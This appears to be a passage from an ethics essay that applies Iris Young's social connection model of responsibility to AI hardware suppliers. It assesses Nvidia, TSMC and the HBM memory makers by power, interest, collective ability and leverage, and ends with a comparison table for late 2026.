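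A supplier that rejected every accusation of complicity could still have a responsibility of this kind. The idea is a somewhat loose fit for frontier AI, because Young was writing about systems that leave large groups open to domination or deprivation while others benefit, whereas an AI catastrophe could also harm chip executives and their families. The comparison is still reasonable, because the people who bear most of the risk are largely not the ones who profit from it.

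The AI hardware chain is also much shorter and more concentrated than the clothing trade. The companies that make HBM are easy to list, whereas nobody could trace a shirt through 2,000 suppliers to establish a particular shopper's responsibility. Young's model is therefore less necessary here as a substitute for blame, but it is still useful for deciding who should do what.

Elsewhere, Young proposed four considerations for that decision: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. Power is a reason to ask the most of Nvidia, which can set terms for its customers directly, and then of TSMC and SK Hynix, which are the hardest to replace. Privilege, meaning how much a participant gains from the system, barely distinguishes Nvidia from SK Hynix, since the AI boom has enriched both.

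Interest is about who stands to gain from change. Young had in mind mainly the people an injustice harms, who often know most about it. Suppliers also have a smaller interest, because a serious accident could lead governments to restrict AI training just after the suppliers had built factories to supply it.

Collective ability is whether a group can already act together. The memory makers have a standards body, JEDEC, and all four suppliers belong to the Responsible Business Alliance, so they could agree on common safety questions without creating a new organisation. Cartel law stops them from going much further, but they could also ask governments for rules that bind everyone, which would remove the fear of losing customers to a less demanding rival.

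Sharma (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism*, applies Young's ideas to AI supply chains and finds that power is concentrated downstream, in large multinational companies. This is a reason to expect more of Nvidia, the cloud companies and the developers. But Sharma is concerned with mining and exploited labour, and the firms with the most power over a mine may not have the most power over how many accelerators are made. In a memory shortage, upstream suppliers hold much of the power over accelerator output.

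### Whether the suppliers are still overlooked

By late 2026, the memory makers were well known. Newspapers reported SK Hynix's record profits and Samsung's recovery, and consumers noticed the effect on PC prices. But the coverage was mostly about prices, profits and how long the shortage would last. Analysts asked TSMC's chief executive about capacity, spending and Intel. Few people seemed to be asking whether these suppliers shared responsibility for the AI models.

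Widder and Wong (2023), in *Thinking Upstream*, argued that AI ethics usually focuses on a component or its later effects and neglects the supply chain behind it. They cited interviews in which software developers near the start of the chain thought their work too general-purpose to need ethical scrutiny, while those further along felt unable to fix the problems they inherited. A memory maker could also call ordinary DRAM too general-purpose to need scrutiny, but that excuse is much less convincing for HBM. Attard-Frost and Widder (2024), in *The Ethics of AI Value Chains*, found that the AI laws then taking shape in the European Union and Canada set no requirements for hardware.

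Specialists now pay more attention to these suppliers. The US government called HBM critical to AI when it restricted exports, the MIRI treaty would put inspectors in memory factories, and the OECD's guidance covers semiconductor manufacturers. The first two treat suppliers mainly as places where a government can control AI, and only the OECD addresses what a supplier should do on its own initiative.

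Public attention can change how much blame a company bears for later sales, though it can't create blame for a sale that was innocent. A company that has answered journalists' questions about dangerous models can no longer say that the issue never occurred to it. Attention can also make a company act. Widder and Wong recall that Nike at first disowned conditions in its suppliers' factories and accepted responsibility only after public pressure. Shoppers could avoid Nike's products, as they can Samsung's phones and televisions, but few people could boycott SK Hynix or TSMC. Campaigners may therefore have good practical reasons to concentrate on Nvidia or Samsung, but that doesn't make the other companies less responsible.

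### The five companies compared

These judgements are for late 2026. They consider TSMC only as a packager and the memory makers mainly as suppliers of HBM.

| Feature | Nvidia | TSMC | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity of the product | Moderate: developers can train on other accelerators | High: most leading accelerators need its packaging | High: competitive accelerators need HBM | High: competitive accelerators need HBM | High: competitive accelerators need HBM |
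| Scarcity | Low for its designs: parts limit how many accelerators it can sell | Fairly high: packaging is close to limiting output | High: demand for HBM exceeds supply | High: it has effectively sold its HBM for 2027 | High: the shortage makes even a smaller supply valuable |
| Difficulty of replacement | Moderate: rivals could use its memory and packaging, but would need time and new software | Very high: rivals lack the capacity and would need years to build it | High: supply might take about two years to recover | Fairly high: supply might take about a year to recover | Lower: supply might recover in about seven months |
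| Specificity to AI | High: its accelerators have few other uses | High: AI takes most CoWoS capacity | High: HBM has few other uses | High: HBM has few other uses | High: HBM has few other uses |
| Knowledge | High: it works closely with cloud companies and developers | Fairly high: it checks the progress of its customers' data centres | Fairly high: it is Nvidia's partner, and two developers have approached it | Fairly high: it signed the Seoul safety commitments and a letter of intent with OpenAI | Moderate: it knows that HBM is for AI, but seems to have had less direct contact with developers |
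| Leverage | High: it chooses its customers and designs what they buy | High for now: most customers have no alternative before 2027 | High during the shortage: Nvidia cannot easily do without it | Fairly high and growing: it now has approved HBM4 and a rising market share | Limited: it has two larger rivals |
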